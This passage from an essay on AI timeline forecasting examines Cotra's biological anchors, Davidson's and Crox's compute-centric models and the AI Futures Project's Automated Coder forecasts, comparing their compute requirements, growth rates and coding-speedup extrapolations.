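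Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's new methods have not appeared, since developers still train large neural networks and the results still improve fairly predictably with scale. But Yudkowsky didn't require a wholly new kind of AI. He wrote that even a modest change would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, the design in which a model like Kimi K3 uses only a few of its experts for each token, although he didn't expect much to come of it. Threefold progress a year cuts the compute needed ninefold in two years, so by his own test he was right that Cotra's date was too late. However, a better number in her model was enough to correct the error, and he had thought the model beyond repair.

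### Did the choice of anchor matter?

Alexander also claims that the anchors hardly affected the result. If you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes.

This is true only because the medium-horizon anchor is in the middle. Its median is 3 x 10^34 FLOP, or about 10^34.5, and the weighted average of all six exponents is 34.6. Keeping only a different anchor would give a different answer. The table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and shows when each anchor's median would come within reach if effective compute kept growing at a constant rate.

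| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 x 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 x 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten years. At the slower rate, switching from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one moves the date by 13 years, so in 2020 the choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the growth rate. At the faster rate, the same switch moves it by seven years.

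In 2022 Alexander gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor less, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he also assumed less spending and a slower fall in hardware prices, which delay the date, and faster algorithmic progress, which brings it forward. Because he changed all of these at once, the result doesn't show how much the anchor weights alone moved the median.

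The best test is a later model by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's framework inspired the model, according to Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, but the model adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) made two changes to the model and reported the effect of each, whereas Alexander writes that Epoch's growth figures move the model's date to 2030.

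| Change to Davidson's model | Year AI could automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 date is the mean of several scenarios that include both changes. Crox describes the change in growth as an increase from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. This is a larger correction than Alexander's, but it still moved the date less than the new requirement did.

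Crox lowered the requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 x 10^32 by looking at AI systems instead of brains. He put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP and guessed that they could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude, so going from 2.5 percent takes a little over five. Crox admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground in data and would accept anything from 1 to 10. His result shows that the requirement matters, but with a starting point this uncertain, it doesn't prove that the original requirement was wrong.

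### Today's training runs against the anchors

If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, they had reached about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. If algorithms have also become three times more efficient each year, matching those runs with 2020 methods would take roughly 10^30 FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

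Even so, it is about 100 times the lifetime anchor's median. It is a tenth of the short-horizon median and about 1/30,000 of the medium-horizon median.

With that much training compute, AI systems do a good deal of skilled work. When Alexander wrote his review, the best models could complete many tasks that take a person hours and were close to completing a full day's work. They have since passed that level. They also make programmers faster, though estimates of the speedup vary. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a study by the evaluator METR that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this estimate was too low. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that they worked about four times as fast.

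Alexander mixes up two meanings of "horizon" when he takes the growing length of these tasks as proof that the anchor with a horizon of seconds was too low. METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length describes how the model learns. Models that did much of their learning one word at a time, with a horizon of about a second, can now do work that takes a person hours. If anything, this suggests that skills carry over from short examples to long tasks, which favours the lower anchors. Developers have also trained models on longer tasks, so the effective horizon is probably more than a second, but nobody has shown that it has to be months.

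Whether the record rules out an anchor depends on which kind of AI the forecast was about. On Cotra's definition of transformative AI, the lifetime anchor's median was too low. Davidson's AGI has to perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional, and today's models don't, so it also requires more compute than has been used so far. Someone who already counts today's models as human-level would conclude that the lifetime anchor, or the lower part of the short-horizon one, was about right.

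We couldn't work out the brain's compute from an arrival date either. Suppose human-level AI arrives at 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms. That fits a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s with a short horizon about as well as a brain of 10^13 FLOP/s with a medium one. It is much harder to square with a requirement based on 10^21 FLOP/s, which raises even the short-horizon anchor to about 10^37 FLOP. The neuroscientists who trained the seven-layer network could still be right about the neuron, but their figure would have no bearing on how much compute AI needs.

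### Forecasts that leave the brain out

The AI Futures Model, which the same group maintains, still tracks effective compute. It estimates how much is enough from measurements of AI systems, whereas Cotra based her estimate on the brain. Its first target is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.

The first version estimated the requirement by extending METR's task lengths, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer, or whether any finite length does. The August 2026 version adds two other measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of model ability. The other, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

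A simplified version of the uplift method extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. METR's lowest figure is a 1.04-fold speed-up, a gain of 0.04, and starting from it requires 8.9 doublings and gives 2030. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives the middle of 2027.

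In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Forecasts the group has published since then give slightly earlier dates and assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. They also distinguish the Automated Coder from an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second kind of AI is much closer to what Cotra was trying to forecast.

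New data can correct these methods within months, which is a large advantage over brain anchors. Nostalgebraist's objection still applies, because the answer depends on a few guesses, such as the 20-fold threshold. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that his three methods gave almost the same date, but the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit what they already believed. Yudkowsky had the same complaint about the anchors. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet years ago and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if one method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition probably came before the numbers.

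Effective compute may be becoming less useful as a measure. The August update calls the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines a model's ability "increasingly fraught", and the group's website now shows an index of measured ability by default instead.

None of these forecasts needs a figure for the brain's FLOP/s. Crox's does depend on brains in one place, because it uses Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between slight and full automation. Davidson based that gap on seven considerations, one of which was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. In his most aggressive scenario, Crox cut the whole gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude. At 12-fold growth a year, a cut of that size brings the date forward by about 17 months.
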